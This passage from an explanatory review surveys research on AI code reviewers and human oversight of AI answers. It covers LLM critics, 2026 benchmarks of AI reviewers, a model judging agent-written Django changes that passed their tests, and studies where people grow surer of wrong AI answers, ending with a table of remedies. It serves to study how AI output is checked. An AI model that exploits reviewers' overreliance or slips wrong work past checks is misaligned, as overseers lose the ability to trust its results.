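*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues from the same year, was more favourable to AI help. The researchers trained a model specifically to criticise code, using programs into which people had inserted bugs. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they seem to have helped mostly by rejecting the model's false alarms. The two studies don't really conflict, because Tufano's GPT-4 had no special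 training for review and worked from a one-sentence request.

### What AI reviewers can do in 2026

AI reviewers have improved since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In February 2026, the best model named the bug in one of its top five comments 47.7% of the time. By July, a newer model did so 71.9% of the time, and each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

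The same models did worse on a large company's private code, by up to 25.5%. One reason is that a reviewer could see the bug from the changed lines alone in 46% of the open-source changes but only 23% of the private ones. For the rest, a reviewer had to know something about the wider system. The benchmark also checks only whether the AI found one known bug, so it does not measure how many of the other comments were false alarms.

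The study calculates that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in the collection, because people had found half of them before the merge and the AI found 64.2% of the other half. But this assumes that people would still find everything they found without the AI. Tufano's developers did not behave that way, so a real team could well do worse unless people read the code before they see the AI's comments.

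Reviewers face a harder task when the code has already passed its tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's models review 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard, based mainly on stronger tests. These defects were silent, like those in the agent experiment, but real AI systems had made them.

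At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 55% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones, for about 12 cents per review. At its lowest, it caught 33%. Its d′ at the highest setting was about 1.7, compared with 0.6 for the people who judged assertions. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but an AI that catches half of the wrong changes the tests missed and rarely raises a false alarm is clearly useful. If 17% of incoming changes were wrong, about 9% of those it approved at that setting would be wrong.

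The 55% may be too low. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failed test may check for something that was not in the original request, so approving them may have been reasonable. But Claude Opus 5.5 made that judgement itself, and no person checked it. Two of the study's authors also work on Trust My Bot, a tool that relies on AI review, although the finding that no setting caught much more than half of the faults does little to promote such a tool.

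Asking the same AI again may not help. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the reviews, all 20 verdicts stayed the same. Getting the same answer twice may reassure people, but it adds almost no evidence.

### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

When people doubt an AI's answer and research it themselves, they can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers first said how likely each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability.

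After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more when the answer was right. They ended up right on 74% of the questions and GPT-4 on 75%, so they would have done just as well by accepting all of its answers. Half of the participants also received a checklist written by GPT-4, but they did no better. Recchia and colleagues offered some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but people still became surer of wrong answers.

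The researchers blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and confirming each one may make the whole answer seem more reliable. Similarly, a reviewer of the billing function in the agent experiment could become more confident after each correct result without ever testing a refund. The vague comments in the study of assertions also raised confidence without improving accuracy.

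But confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. The questions were hard for people outside the field, and ordinary web pages may have pointed to the wrong answer. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time, so they made about as many mistakes as the people who saw them. A code reviewer also has an advantage over someone reading about surgery, because a single test with a refund can prove the function wrong.

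In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed similar questions with an AI model, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Those who had read both sides were right more often when the model's own answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference. But they were worse at judging how likely they were to be right, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 (lower is better). The other group had mostly trusted the model, which was right on three questions out of four, so their high confidence was usually justified.

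### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on detection | Effect on self-knowledge | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about others' error rates | Probably a small gain | Estimates closer to the truth, still too optimistic | Weak: 55 students building spreadsheets |
| Regular, detailed feedback | Possible gain | Better calibration in other fields | Good elsewhere, little for code review |
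| Estimating from readers' overlap | None unless it prompts another reading | Usually too optimistic with fewer than four readers | Moderate: real readers, but not of code |
| Planting known defects | May make people look harder | Gives a detection rate, probably too high | Weak: mostly reasoning |
| Starting from an AI's review | No clear gain with GPT-4 | Confidence hardly changes, however good the review is | Moderate: one small experiment with an old model |
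| Adding a 2026 AI reviewer as a separate check | Probably a large gain | Not measured | Good for the AI alone, untested for teams |
| Researching an AI's answer | No better than accepting it | More confidence, even in wrong answers | Moderate: 106 people, not code |
| Reading arguments for both answers | Gain when the AI is wrong | Slightly worse calibration | Weak: not planned in advance, not code |
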